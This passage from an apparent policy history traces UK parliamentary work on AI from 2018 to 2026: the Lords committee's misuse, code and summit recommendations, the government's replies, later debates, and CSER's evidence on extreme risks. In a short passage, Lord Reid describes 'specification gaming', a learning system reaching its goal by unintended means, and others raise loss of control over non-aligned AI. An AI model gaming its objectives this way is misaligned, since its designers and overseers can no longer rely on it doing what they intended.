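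The first half of the recommendation has a clear source in Cambridge. CFI's researchers had complained that their colleagues were naive about misuse, and the Committee wanted every applicant to think about it. Briers had also spoken of a duty to prevent obvious misuse. Hankin's suggestion about a code probably explains the Turing Institute's role.

The Committee cited nobody for the idea of using grants to enforce the duty. Brundage and colleagues had made a similar recommendation, urging researchers to take the possible harmful uses of their work seriously and to let these influence their priorities. But none of their four main recommendations mentions grants, and the Committee did not cite them in this part of its report. The similarity may come from shared sources, or the idea may simply be common sense.

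The Committee accepted CFI's account of the problem but did not adopt the proposal to withhold research. It chose a remedy that applies before the research starts instead of when it is finished. A scientist can change a plan more easily than suppress a result, and no censor is needed. But applicants know least about their results at the beginning. Briers told the Committee at the same hearing that it was very difficult to foresee what AI research would produce in five years' time, and so how people might misuse it. An applicant may therefore write a sensible paragraph about misuse and then discover something it did not cover. A check before publication would catch such a case, and the two measures could have worked together.

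### The government's answer

The *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) answered the proposed grant condition with the view of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the new body that brought together the national research councils. UKRI agreed with the recommendation and recognised that people might misuse AI research. It added that it already assessed ethical issues when experts reviewed applications, and used a more specific framework for responsible research "where appropriate". It said these processes would take account of concerns about AI.

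The reply offered agreement in principle but no new rule. The Committee had asked funders to *insist* that every applicant in AI provide a statement about misuse, with details of prevention. UKRI said it would consider misuse within procedures that covered all the sciences, but did not promise to add a question to its forms or to refuse money to applicants who ignored the subject. The reply did not mention the universities, to which the Committee had addressed the same recommendation. An ethical review can also miss misuse if the reviewers look mainly at how a project treats its participants and their data. For example, a program that writes persuasive text may harm nobody in the laboratory but be misused later.

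The UK Government deferred its response to the conclusion about advice to researchers. It grouped this conclusion with eight other recommendations about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and said it would soon consult on the Centre's role. It said the Committee's report would make "an invaluable contribution" to the Centre's development and first work programme, but did not say whether that programme would cover misuse of research. Ministers welcomed the recommendation on cyber security and said that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would consider both the risks and the opportunities of AI in developing the strategy.

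### Withholding research after 2018

The question that the Committee had passed over became practical within a year. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English, but at first released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the system for "malicious purposes", according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November.

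OpenAI's caution resembles CFI's proposal, but the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other. The connection with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is better documented, because three of its authors were on OpenAI's staff when it appeared. The paper asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing" their findings, and suggested assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern. It deliberately stopped short of a specific solution and named no percentage. Some of OpenAI's staff knew the argument, but this does not prove that it was decisive.

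The case for a staged release is that it allows more time before the full model is available. Newman, whose analysis of GPT-2 appears in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), thought that policymakers could use this time to consider a system's effects, and users could reflect on what they were doing with it. But a delay holds back the benefits as well as the harm, and independent researchers cannot properly evaluate a model when they have only part of it. The second drawback is more awkward for a company that says its model is dangerous, because outsiders then have to rely on the company's own assessment.

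The same paper can help people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them, as *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out, so whether publication does harm on balance depends on which group makes better use of it. The paper also notes that AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, as Hankin did when he spoke of bug bounties. Those ideas do not fully carry over to AI. A software company that learns of a flaw can repair it, which limits the damage from later publication, although Hankin's own examples show that many users never install the repair. No such repair exists for people's tendency to trust a well-written message. Where no quick defence exists, early publication helps the attacker more, but a long silence may leave the public unprepared.

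Researchers can also choose between several types of release, rather than only whether to publish. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) asks, among other things, when to use each type, how to decide and who should take part. Researchers already make such choices when they promote some results heavily and others hardly at all, and their usual practice is often not the most open one available. Biotechnology and computer security had institutions for such decisions, but AI had none, and CFI's 1% would have required one.

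The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) was concerned about who would control such an institution. It warned that a company with an interest in a model might suppress unwelcome findings about it and call this responsible release. Reviewers might exaggerate the dangers of work by marginalised researchers. Secrecy might also discourage legitimate research and encourage people to rebuild a system underground, without proper controls. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen the first of these abuses. They wrote that nobody should use fears about misuse to justify secrecy that was really motivated by competition, and they wanted anyone who restricted publication to explain why in public. Critics could then examine the reasons given, although this would not stop a determined company.

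Machine-learning researchers were open to some restraint. In the survey, those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support a strong norm of seriously discussing the ethical implications of work before publication. The survey did not show whether such review would work. On openness, respondents preferred encouragement to compulsion, much as Briers had.

By 2025 and 2026 the argument was more about finished models than about papers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sold online access to their most capable models without releasing them, while others, including DeepSeek in China, let anyone download theirs. Brundage and colleagues had discussed the first arrangement, which they called "central access", in 2018. They saw that it could spread the benefits of a technology while making misuse harder, but asked how long it would last once more people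 had the computing power and skill to build their own systems. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code would be enough, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models private, so the practice is weak evidence that the safety argument prevailed. The Lords' condition would have had little effect on such companies, because they did not depend on research grants.

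## The AI code and the proposed global summit

In the last chapter of its 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence advised against a general AI law, proposed a voluntary code of conduct based on five principles, and asked the government to convene a global summit. The centres' influence is harder to trace here than in the passage on misuse. Paragraphs 372 to 420, which contain these proposals, have 80 footnotes, most of which credit companies, law firms, academics and campaign groups. One refers to CFI, and none to FHI or CSER.

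### Existing law and existing regulators

Several witnesses thought Britain already had most of the law it needed. The trade association techUK, which represented more than 950 companies, expected data protection rules to deal with the main concerns. Robert Fisher and six colleagues wrote that most AI is part of products that the law already regulates. Kemp Little warned that detailed legislation might be almost out of date by the time Parliament passed it. Joseph Reger told members that AI "does not need regulation because it is a competitive race", but CFI's researchers considered such a race dangerous in itself.

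Others wanted immediate action. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics said that nobody could guarantee unbiased algorithms, and the law firm Bristows argued that strong rules could help AI by winning public trust, as they had in aviation. But the Committee remarked that few witnesses had given it "any clear sense" of which regulations to consider. The complaint was fair, and it applied to the centres too. FHI had asked for a commitment to the common good, and Simon Beard's group had warned that government intervention could make catastrophic risk worse.

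In paragraph 386 the Committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". Chris Reed had told the Committee that no single regime could suit every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, predicted that companies would stop calling their products AI to avoid an AI-specific law. Wooldridge preferred to start from existing data protection law. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Bostrom agreed with Wooldridge that there should be no general AI law, though the Committee did not cite him on this.

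The Committee also preferred existing regulators to a new one for AI. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, had asked for an independent supervisory body, but the Open Rights Group feared that it would overlap with existing ones. Under the Committee's plan, each regulator would handle AI in its own sector, and the Government Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would look for gaps in regulation. The Information Commissioner, who enforced data protection law, had compared her office's task to "changing a tyre on a moving car". The Committee worried about the extra work for regulators, so it wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether they had enough money and staff.

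This arrangement suits narrow AI well. A medical regulator understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and a financial regulator can recognise an unfair loan. It suits the centres' main worry much less well, because a laboratory that trains a very general system but has not yet sold it may not fall within any regulator's sector. The search for gaps could have found this one, but the Committee did not suggest looking for it.

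### How the code would work

Many organisations were already writing their own ethical principles. IBM had three, the software company Sage had five, and Nesta had just drafted ten for public bodies. The Committee welcomed this work but thought it lacked co-ordination. It also wondered what would happen to a company that broke its own rules. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how it ensured compliance, he struggled to answer and said that this was "not my core thinking" as a technologist. Mike Lynch wanted legislation. He doubted that voluntary measures could work, since he saw no agreement on what was acceptable.

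The Committee proposed a voluntary code that might later become the basis of a law. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would draw it up "with a degree of urgency", with help from the AI Council and the Turing Institute. Public and private organisations that developed or used AI could sign up. The code would include checklists for designers and worked examples, and some sectors would have their own versions. Signatories would need to have considered setting up an ethics board but would not be required to have one.

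The Committee suggested that the Centre, or a similar body, could check whether signatories kept to the code and advise those that did not. In extreme cases it might withdraw its "seal of approval". There would be no fines and, at least at first, no legal duty to take part. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a member of the Committee, told the Lords that November that the aim was "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate*, 2018).

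The Committee followed Wooldridge's advice on legislation but went further than he wanted on ethics. He had told members that he was not convinced AI needed its own ethical guidelines.

Losing a seal could hurt a company that sells to a cautious public, and the investor Eileen Burbidge argued that customers would prefer companies with visible ethical procedures. But the loss would not matter to a criminal, or to a foreign laboratory that had never signed up. Like compensation, this penalty would also come too late if the disaster were irreversible.

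Cambridge may have had an indirect role in the code through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was chosen to write it. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with bringing AI governance into the Centre's remit. This is the university's own assessment of its influence, and it does not cover the wording of the code's principles.

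### The five principles and the ten commandments

In paragraph 417 the Committee offered five principles as a starting point:

1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI should operate "on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have a right to an education that lets them "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI.
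5. Nobody should ever give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The fourth is an odd fit for a code that companies would sign, because it describes a duty of the state.

None of the code's five principles has a footnote, though the report has footnotes for almost everything else. Their immediate source seems to have been Croft. He presented ten "commandments" for AI at a seminar in London on 27 February 2018, two weeks before the Committee ordered its report to be printed, according to Middleton's *Top priest shares 'The Ten Commandments of A.I.' for ethical computing* (2018). In 2022 he told the Lords that there had originally been ten commandments, which the Committee had "wisely whittled down" (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, 2022).

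All five of the Committee's principles have a counterpart in Croft's ten commandments, which Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'* gives in full. The Committee changed "transparency" to "intelligibility" and added "deceive" to a commandment against giving AI the power to "hurt or destroy". The addition may be what remains of another commandment, which said that nobody should use AI to subvert democracy, truth or courtesy in public debate. The Committee left out Croft's commandments on reducing inequality and on enhancing human labour instead of replacing it.

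### The common good

The first principle states a purpose but forbids very little. A company that built a system to exploit the public would break it. But most commercial products benefit both their customers and their owners, and the Committee gave no test for deciding when private gain had displaced the common good. Croft later explained the phrase as "not the profit of the few". By 2022 he was arguing that the wealth from AI would not be fairly shared without domestic and international regulation and investment, which no voluntary code could provide.

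The wording resembles FHI's request to ministers, which Viscount Ridley had read aloud, and Bostrom's reply to a question from Croft at the same hearing. Croft's February list had only "benefit humanity", so "common good" was added to the principle after that list and before the report was printed. In the report it appears beside "benefit of humanity", much as it did in Bostrom's answer.

This makes FHI a plausible source for the phrase, but the evidence is circumstantial. Croft had already used it in an August 2017 blog post, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide to the Key Issues*, before the Committee had heard any witnesses. He wanted Christians to contribute to the debate about AI "for the sake of the common good". The phrase has a long history in Christian social thought, so Croft, a bishop, need not have taken it from FHI.

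Another possible source is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders spoke at the conference that led to the list, and that CFI and FHI sent representatives. Bostrom's answer resembled the last principle, "Common Good", which would allow people to develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit, not for that of a single state or organisation.

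The Committee's version is broader than the Asilomar principle because it applies to all AI. It is also vaguer, because it omits the contrast between benefiting all humanity and benefiting one state or organisation, which gave the Asilomar principle its force. A company racing to build superintelligence for its own advantage would plainly break the Asilomar principle, but under the Committee's code it could argue that everyone would eventually gain.

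The larger difference is that the Committee's five principles include nothing on the safety measures the Asilomar signatories wanted, and do not contain the word "safety". The signatories asked for AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. They also wanted developers to co-operate so that nobody cut corners on safety. The Committee did not mention Asilomar when it reviewed other ethical initiatives, so it is impossible to tell whether members considered and rejected these ideas.

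A principle about the common good cannot fill this gap, because it covers only developers' aims, and the centres were worried about mistakes as well as bad intentions. A laboratory could sincerely try to benefit humanity and still build a system it could not control.

### "Hurt, destroy or deceive"

The fifth principle is the strictest and the hardest to interpret. Many readers thought it was about weapons. The World Economic Forum (2018) linked it to "concerns around killer robots", and Croft used it in 2022 to argue for a United Nations treaty on them. On that reading, it forbids weapons that find and attack people without a human decision, such as the flying landmine that Wooldridge described to the Committee. Because it includes the word "deceive", it would also cover a program that ran frauds by itself.

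Others read it more broadly. In April 2018 a post on the UK Human Rights Blog about machines that might outstrip human intelligence called it the report's main recommendation. The wording allows this reading because it does not mention weapons and applies to AI of any kind. Croft also knew the argument about superintelligence. In a blog post of August 2017, he had introduced Bostrom's book and the question of whether humanity could control what it created. In 2016 FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested to MPs a similar line against letting machines decide to take lives.

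The choice between the readings depends largely on whether "power" means authority or ability. If it means authority, the principle forbids people from authorising a machine to harm anyone. This covers an autonomous weapon, whose owner has decided that it may kill, but not the accident that worried FHI, in which a system does harm that nobody authorised.

If "power" means ability, the principle covers that accident, because it would stop anybody from building a system able to destroy people on its own initiative. But this reading is far too broad. It also covers a driverless car, which can kill a pedestrian without any human deciding that it should, and a poker program that deceives its opponent by bluffing. The Committee did not want to ban either. For the broad reading to work, somebody would have had to define how much harm a system must be able to do before the rule applied, and how its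 developer could show that people would stay in control. The Committee left the detail of the code to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation but did not ask it to settle these questions.

The narrow reading is probably closer to what the Committee meant. The Committee's verb, "vested", normally describes the granting of authority. Croft told the Lords in 2018 that general AI was probably more than a generation away, and that it was the present uses of AI that had kept him awake during the inquiry. The narrow reading still involves one catastrophic risk, since autonomous weapons in large enough numbers could kill a great many people, but it does not include loss of control.

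### A summit in London

The Committee began its argument for a summit by acknowledging that Britain could not match American and Chinese investment, and it called vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful". Canada had concentrated on bringing researchers home and Germany on manufacturing. The Committee thought Britain could specialise in ethical AI, for which it had suitable universities, law firms and diplomats. Bostrom had recommended much the same when he spoke of the moral high ground, but the Committee again did not cite him.

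In paragraph 397 the Committee did credit CFI's researchers in Cambridge with warning of an "AI arms race", in which countries seeking more sophisticated AI might disregard safety and ethics. The footnote cites Appendix 5, the note of the visit to DeepMind, which contains nothing about an arms race. The note of the visit to CFI is in Appendix 6.

This warning was about haste in developing AI of any kind, so it was broader than the Asilomar list's warning about weapons. The Committee took it seriously and wrote two paragraphs later that Britain should help steer AI "in a more co-operative direction", away from the "riskier and ultimately less beneficial vision" of a global arms race. It added that Britain's own choices would achieve nothing if the rest of the world took a different approach.

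In paragraph 403 the Committee therefore recommended that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019. All interested governments would take part, together with large and small companies, academics and civil society, "on as equal a footing as possible". They would draw up a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI, in line with existing international arrangements. The Committee described the plan somewhat differently in its summary, where the government would work with state-sponsored AI organisations in other leading countries and the summit would also set norms for the design and regulation of AI.

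The Committee did not say what these norms should be. The Law Gazette reported that the five principles would be the starting point for the summit's framework, but the Committee had offered them as a starting point for the British code. The confusion is understandable, because UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) described a code for adoption "nationally, and internationally". If the summit had adopted the five principles, it would have had no rule about the problem CFI had raised, because none of them covers whether a country or company should slow down when its rivals do not.

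The Committee thought the American government relatively uninterested in AI and saw few signs that China wished to limit its own intrusive uses of the technology. This gave Britain a reason to take the initiative, but also a reason to expect little from a summit, because an agreement to avoid an AI race needs the leading countries to take part. China had, however, written to the Committee that it hoped for closer co-operation with Britain. Britain eventually hosted a global AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four years later than the Committee had proposed.

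## The official replies and Parliament's return to the subject, 2018–2021

Ministers answered the Committee in June 2018. They accepted its advice against a general law on AI, left the AI code to a body they were still setting up, and did not mention the proposed summit. They also did not discuss artificial general intelligence or catastrophic risk. Peers came a little closer to these subjects when they debated the Committee's report that November. The centres had a much better opportunity to raise them in 2021, when another Lords committee asked how Britain should prepare for extreme risks of every kind.

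### The government response

The UK Government replied to the 74 recommendations one at a time or in small groups. On regulation it simply agreed. A group of ministers would look for rules that needed to change, and a £10 million fund would help regulators try new approaches. The ministers' group could in principle have found the gap in regulation that mattered most to the centres, concerning the laboratory that trains a very general system but has not yet sold it. But the group's stated task was the different one of finding where regulation had to adapt "to support emerging technologies".

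Ministers left the AI code to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would choose its projects after a public consultation. They said that some "high level themes" on ethics were emerging, many of them not new. They neither endorsed nor rejected the five principles and did not promise that the Centre would write a code.

Ministers' reply on the summit is odder. The Committee wanted to steer AI away from an international race and had recommended holding a summit in London by the end of 2019. Ministers responded with two paragraphs on how Britain would compete, citing its new AI institutions and a package of up to £950 million for the industry as steps to make the country "a global leader on artificial intelligence".

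The Ministry of Defence gave the firmest refusal. It defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Committee had asked it to adopt a definition closer to those of other countries within eight months, but the ministry had "no plans" to do so. Few if any machines in 2018 could understand a commander's intent, so the British definition excluded weapons that people could already build, such as Wooldridge's flying landmine.

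Ministers also resisted the rule against deploying systems that substantially affect people's lives but cannot explain their decisions. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses of AI would rely on deep learning, and that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients good care. It preferred partial explanations, such as telling a patient how much weight the program gave to each piece of information. This was a reasonable position on scans, where doctors can check a program's accuracy against known cases, but it would be much less reassuring for a system where a single failure could be catastrophic.

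The government's response left out general AI because the Committee had made no recommendation about it. Ministers did agree that the government should monitor the pace of automation and work out which industries it would disrupt and when, but only to prepare for changes in employment.

### The debate of 19 November 2018

Twenty-two peers spoke in the debate, which lasted about three and a half hours. According to the transcript from the House of Lords (2018), Lord Clement-Jones described the background to the inquiry as "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" on one side and blind optimism on the other. He said the Committee belonged to neither camp and was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", who had given money to FHI. He called the government's response a "mixed scorecard" and the Ministry of Defence's position on weapons "deeply worrying", but did not complain that ministers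 had ignored the summit.

Two other members of the Committee spoke about the long term, and both played it down. Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, said that both "killer robots" and general AI were more than a generation away, although Wooldridge had told the Committee a year earlier that a good student could already build such a weapon. Croft also quoted Stephen Cave of CFI, who had said at the launch of the 2018 report that some things, such as democracy, equality and social cohesion, were "too important to be broken".

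In its 2018 report, the Committee had found "little to no progress" towards general AI. Lord Giddens went further. He thought there were "good logical reasons" why it would never arrive, but did not say what they were. He may have meant the argument about meaning that he had put to Wooldridge and Bostrom, which Bostrom had at least partly answered. Giddens did take the international race seriously. He said that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017 had become known as China's "Sputnik moment", and that China, the United States, Russia and others were now competing for pre-eminence.

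#### Lord Rees

As a co-founder of CSER and a member of the House, Martin Rees was the speaker best placed to put the centres' case. He praised the 2018 report as "timely and balanced". In his speech, published separately as Rees, in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, he argued mainly from uncertainty. He said that few people twenty years earlier had foreseen what smartphones would do, so it would be rash to predict the effects of AI over the next twenty. He also summarised *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and asked that anyone sent to prison or refused credit on a machine's recommendation should be able to see and contest the reasons.

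Rees's most original point was that a program can master a game by playing it millions of times, but to understand people it would have to watch them in real homes and workplaces, where it would learn much more slowly. He thought machines might never overcome this barrier. If they did, they would think and react much faster than people, which could give them "advantages over us". He noted that DeepMind's staff were increasingly confident, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees did not side with either.

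The barrier turned out to be lower than Rees supposed. Language models learn from the enormous amount people have already written, so they can pick up a good deal about human behaviour without waiting for people to act. In January 2021 John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* told peers that he had been playing with one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-3, and found its ability to produce plausible text "quite phenomenal".

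Rees did not mention extinction, or the danger that people might lose control of advanced machines. He spent longer on the need for more and better-paid carers, and his only question to the minister was whether the "earnings of robots" could pay for them. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, who had read about Rees's work on the prospects for humanity, observed that Rees "did not say a great deal on that today". Both Rees and, in 2017, Bostrom were free to raise the subject but spoke mostly about other matters.

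#### Lord Reid and Lord Browne

Two former defence secretaries who were not on the Committee came closer to the centres' concerns. Lord Reid of Cardowan spoke about "specification gaming", in which a learning system achieves its goal by a method its designers never intended. He thought that putting an idea such as "the public good" into a machine's goals would be far harder than making the machine intelligent. This is close to what Bostrom called the control problem, and Reid said it would matter even if machines one day surpassed human intelligence. As a legal and practical remedy, he proposed that every AI system should have a responsible human "parent", with records showing who had written, tested and approved the software.

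Lord Browne of Ladyton declared an interest as a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity that was beginning to work with CSER. He had visited CSER the week before and quoted one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, at length. Avin and two colleagues were about to attend a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Government experts had been discussing these weapons there for years without agreeing on a definition, and Browne predicted they never would. Avin thought Britain was the leading candidate to move the negotiations forward, since the large military powers would not. Browne asked for a full parliamentary inquiry and a wide public discussion.

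CSER's most direct contribution to the debate was about weapons. This suited the House, because the Committee had itself called for such an inquiry and had criticised the official definition. It also gave the minister a definite request, which Rees had not done.

#### The minister's reply

Lord Henley, a business minister, responded to Rees's remark about prediction by agreeing that the country should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" over the next twenty or thirty years. He then grouped his answers under the headings of an earlier review of the AI industry (data, skills, research and the uptake of AI), without discussing the more extreme possibilities. He treated Reid's speech as a contribution on ethics, "particularly in health", and said that the crucial question was liability.

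On regulation, Henley recalled that a man with a red flag once had to walk in front of every motor car, and said that governments had soon seen that this was impeding the industry. The story is a good warning against making rules too early, but it applies only if a government can watch accidents happen and correct its mistake, and the centres were worried about cases in which it could not. On autonomous weapons, Henley said only that Britain continued to engage internationally, and that he "would not want to go much further than that".

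Clement-Jones closed by hoping that the House would return to AI, preferably through a permanent committee.

### The follow-up of 2020

The Committee had dissolved, so the Liaison Committee, which oversees Lords select committees, checked what ministers had done. The House of Lords' inquiry page, *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, describes a single evidence session. The resulting report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out on 18 December 2020.

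According to the House of Lords' *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the report's main conclusions were that the government needed to co-ordinate its AI policy better and to move from deciding what the ethics of AI were to building them into real systems. These were the Committee's concerns from 2018, expressed more impatiently and with no new interest in long-term risk. The second conclusion was awkward for the centres because the five principles of 2018 included a ban on giving AI the autonomous power to hurt people, but probably did not cover an unintended loss of control. If the time for choosing principles had passed, so had the obvious opportunity to add one covering such a loss.

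The minister for digital and culture replied to Clement-Jones on 22 February 2021. In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she welcomed the positive parts of the report and took its warning about complacency seriously. She added that the AI Council, the government's panel of outside advisers, had given similar advice in its "Roadmap".

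### A committee on extreme risks

On 15 October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (the risk committee). It was to consider how Britain assessed and planned for "disruptive national hazards", according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired the committee, and its members included Rees, Browne and Clement-Jones.

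This gave the centres an opening they had lacked in 2017. In the AI inquiry, the researchers had to raise catastrophe themselves, among questions about jobs, data and bias. The risk committee began by asking what witnesses understood by "extreme risk", and also asked how the government could ensure it considered as wide a range of risks as possible.

The standard of proof was different too. In an inquiry into the effects of AI, members wanted to know what the technology was likely to do, so a witness who thought general AI was a long way off could end the discussion. Emergency planners, by contrast, prepare for floods and epidemics that will probably not happen in a given year, because the damage would be very large if they did. The centres had always argued this way about AI, and in emergency planning it was the usual method.

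The pandemic had made the method more persuasive. When the Lords debated the risk committee's report in January 2023, Arbuthnot recalled that officials had expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths in Britain. The actual number by then was about 211,000 (House of Lords, 2023).

CSER also had ties to members of the risk committee. Rees had co-founded the centre, and Browne, who was now a visiting researcher there, declared this at a hearing. Nobody from CSER had testified in public in 2017. For the risk committee's inquiry, the centre lists four contributions: written evidence led by Avin, a paper on foresight methods led by Clarissa Rios Rojas, and oral evidence from Simon Beard on technology and from Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director, on biological risks.

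#### CSER's written evidence

Avin and colleagues began their submission, RSK0063, by defining their terms. In the research they cited, a global catastrophe is a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity or, on a lower threshold, more than 10 million people. They used "extreme risk" to cover both these disasters and existential ones, which can only be addressed before they happen.

They then proposed to analyse every such risk in three parts: a critical system that people depend on and that could be pushed beyond its safe limits, a way the damage could spread around the world, and the reasons people might fail to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, the critical system is the human body, the infection spreads through travel and contact, and governments may notice it too late.

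The same analysis works for AI. Suppose power companies in many countries come to rely on the same control program. The critical system is the electricity supply, a fault would spread because the companies all run the same software, and prevention might fail because no regulator can tell how the program will behave in new conditions. This example does not require general AI. The method helps to find places to intervene, but it does not show how likely the disaster is, which a minister with a limited budget would also want to know.

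The advice on AI was more specific than Beard's 2017 submission, which had warned that governments could make matters worse but had not said how to avoid this. Avin and colleagues asked officials to examine the competitive pressures that lead people to deploy unsafe technology. They wanted investment in regulation, auditing and academic research, so that outsiders could hold developers to account. They also recommended that Britain take an early lead on international limits to military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons. They wrote that the international rules for AI were still unsettled, which gave Britain a "window of opportunity" to influence them.

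#### The hearing on technology

On 13 January 2021 the risk committee questioned Beard and Cave by video, together with Thornhill and Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) runs from Q42 to Q52.

Cave criticised the government's list of national risks, in which digital technology appeared mainly as cyber-attacks and disinformation. He suggested that a committee studying the steam engine 200 years earlier might have made rules to stop boilers exploding but missed the growth of cities, the industrialisation of war and the rise of communism. He said AI was a similarly general technology and would affect almost every other risk on the list. He also thought the list muddled causes with effects, because a flood is a bad outcome while a cyber-attack is an event that may lead to one. He proposed that officials start from a few outcomes they wanted to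 avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how technology could make each more likely.

Beard criticised officials for treating risk as a matter of security and looking only at the immediate future. His example was the Ministry of Defence, which assessed the risks of new technology when buying it, but only under present conditions, although the equipment might be in use for decades. He also said that officials gave much more attention to attacks than to accidents, and very little to weaknesses in whole systems. Their full assessment was secret, so outside experts could not check it.

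Beard said that some people can forecast well for about 12 months, but that there was no real evidence that any individual was better than another beyond that. If he was right, both Wooldridge's view of general AI and the expert surveys that Cotton-Barratt had quoted to MPs were a poor basis for long-term policy. His answer was to bring together people with different kinds of knowledge and to publish how they reached their conclusions.

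When members asked each witness for a single recommendation, Beard said his father had built bridges and had never called them "non-collapsing bridges". He wanted AI engineers likewise to see safety as part of the job. The comparison is attractive but imperfect, because bridge-builders know why bridges fall, whereas Beard had told the peers a little earlier that the science of AI was "nowhere near settled".

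Neither Beard nor Cave mentioned general AI or machines beyond human control, although they were giving evidence to a committee on extreme risks. Thornhill was the only witness to mention existential risk from AI, and he did so in passing, to show how widely experts disagreed, with Stuart Russell at one end of the range and Rodney Brooks at the other. Rees could have followed this up but instead asked whether AI would help hackers more than the people defending against them.

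#### What the risk committee recommended

The risk committee published its report on 3 December 2021. Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating* quotes its verdict that the British system was "deficient and too inflexible to provide the protection the nation needs". PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises the committee's recommendation that the government stop relying on attempts to forecast and reduce separate risks, and instead build general resilience that would help in many kinds of emergency, including unforeseen ones.

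This is close to what CSER's researchers and Cave had advised. But much the same lesson had emerged from Covid-19, and two members already had ties to CSER, so it is hard to say how much the evidence itself contributed.

General resilience has an obvious advantage in preparing for AI, because officials can strengthen the power supply or the food system without first deciding when advanced AI will arrive. It is less suited to the worst cases, because resilience is largely the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it, and recovery from an existential catastrophe is impossible by CSER's own definition. Such preparation might stop a catastrophe from becoming existential, but if people could not control a machine, its builders would need to have done most of the work of preventing harm in advance.

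The change of setting did affect how Rees spoke. In the debate on this report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023) began by saying that his subject would be "newly emergent mega-threats", about which he thought the country was "still in denial". His 2018 speech on AI had been much milder. A pandemic had come between the two speeches, so the setting does not explain all of the difference, but a debate about extreme risks plainly invited him to speak about them.

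### The National Resilience Strategy

While the risk committee was still at work, the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on a new plan for national emergencies. Eight CSER researchers replied on 27 September 2021 with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke et al., 2021), which welcomed the fact that the government now treated catastrophic and existential risks as a category that needed its own plans. Ministers had used neither term in their 2018 response on AI.

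Maas and colleagues still found the draft inconsistent. Officials wrote of adapting to uncertainty, but some of their policies were to identify particular dangers and respond once they occurred. The draft mentioned extreme risks in a later section, but Maas and colleagues wanted them in its opening statement of aims. They also asked what would happen after 2030, the government's target date for its goals, and argued that no country acting alone could make itself resilient to a global risk.

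Ministers had published a National AI Strategy five days before they replied. In it, they promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously and to work with the officials planning for national resilience. Maas and colleagues asked the Cabinet Office to link its resilience planning to the government's work on AI.

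## British policy on advanced AI, 2021–2026

Between 2021 and 2026 British ministers came to accept that people might lose control of advanced AI, which had been the centres' main concern in 2017. They called an international summit on AI safety and paid for a public institute to study the risks. But in December 2026 no British statute gave anyone the power to test the most capable models before release or to stop a company from releasing them. The business secretary was arguing against compulsory testing.

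### The National AI Strategy of 2021

CSER's researchers wanted resilience planning linked to the government's AI strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". The strategy mostly concerned investment, skills and the spread of AI to more industries. In one passage, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, whose aims do not match those of the people it affects, and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". They added that officials would work with the national security agencies to consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

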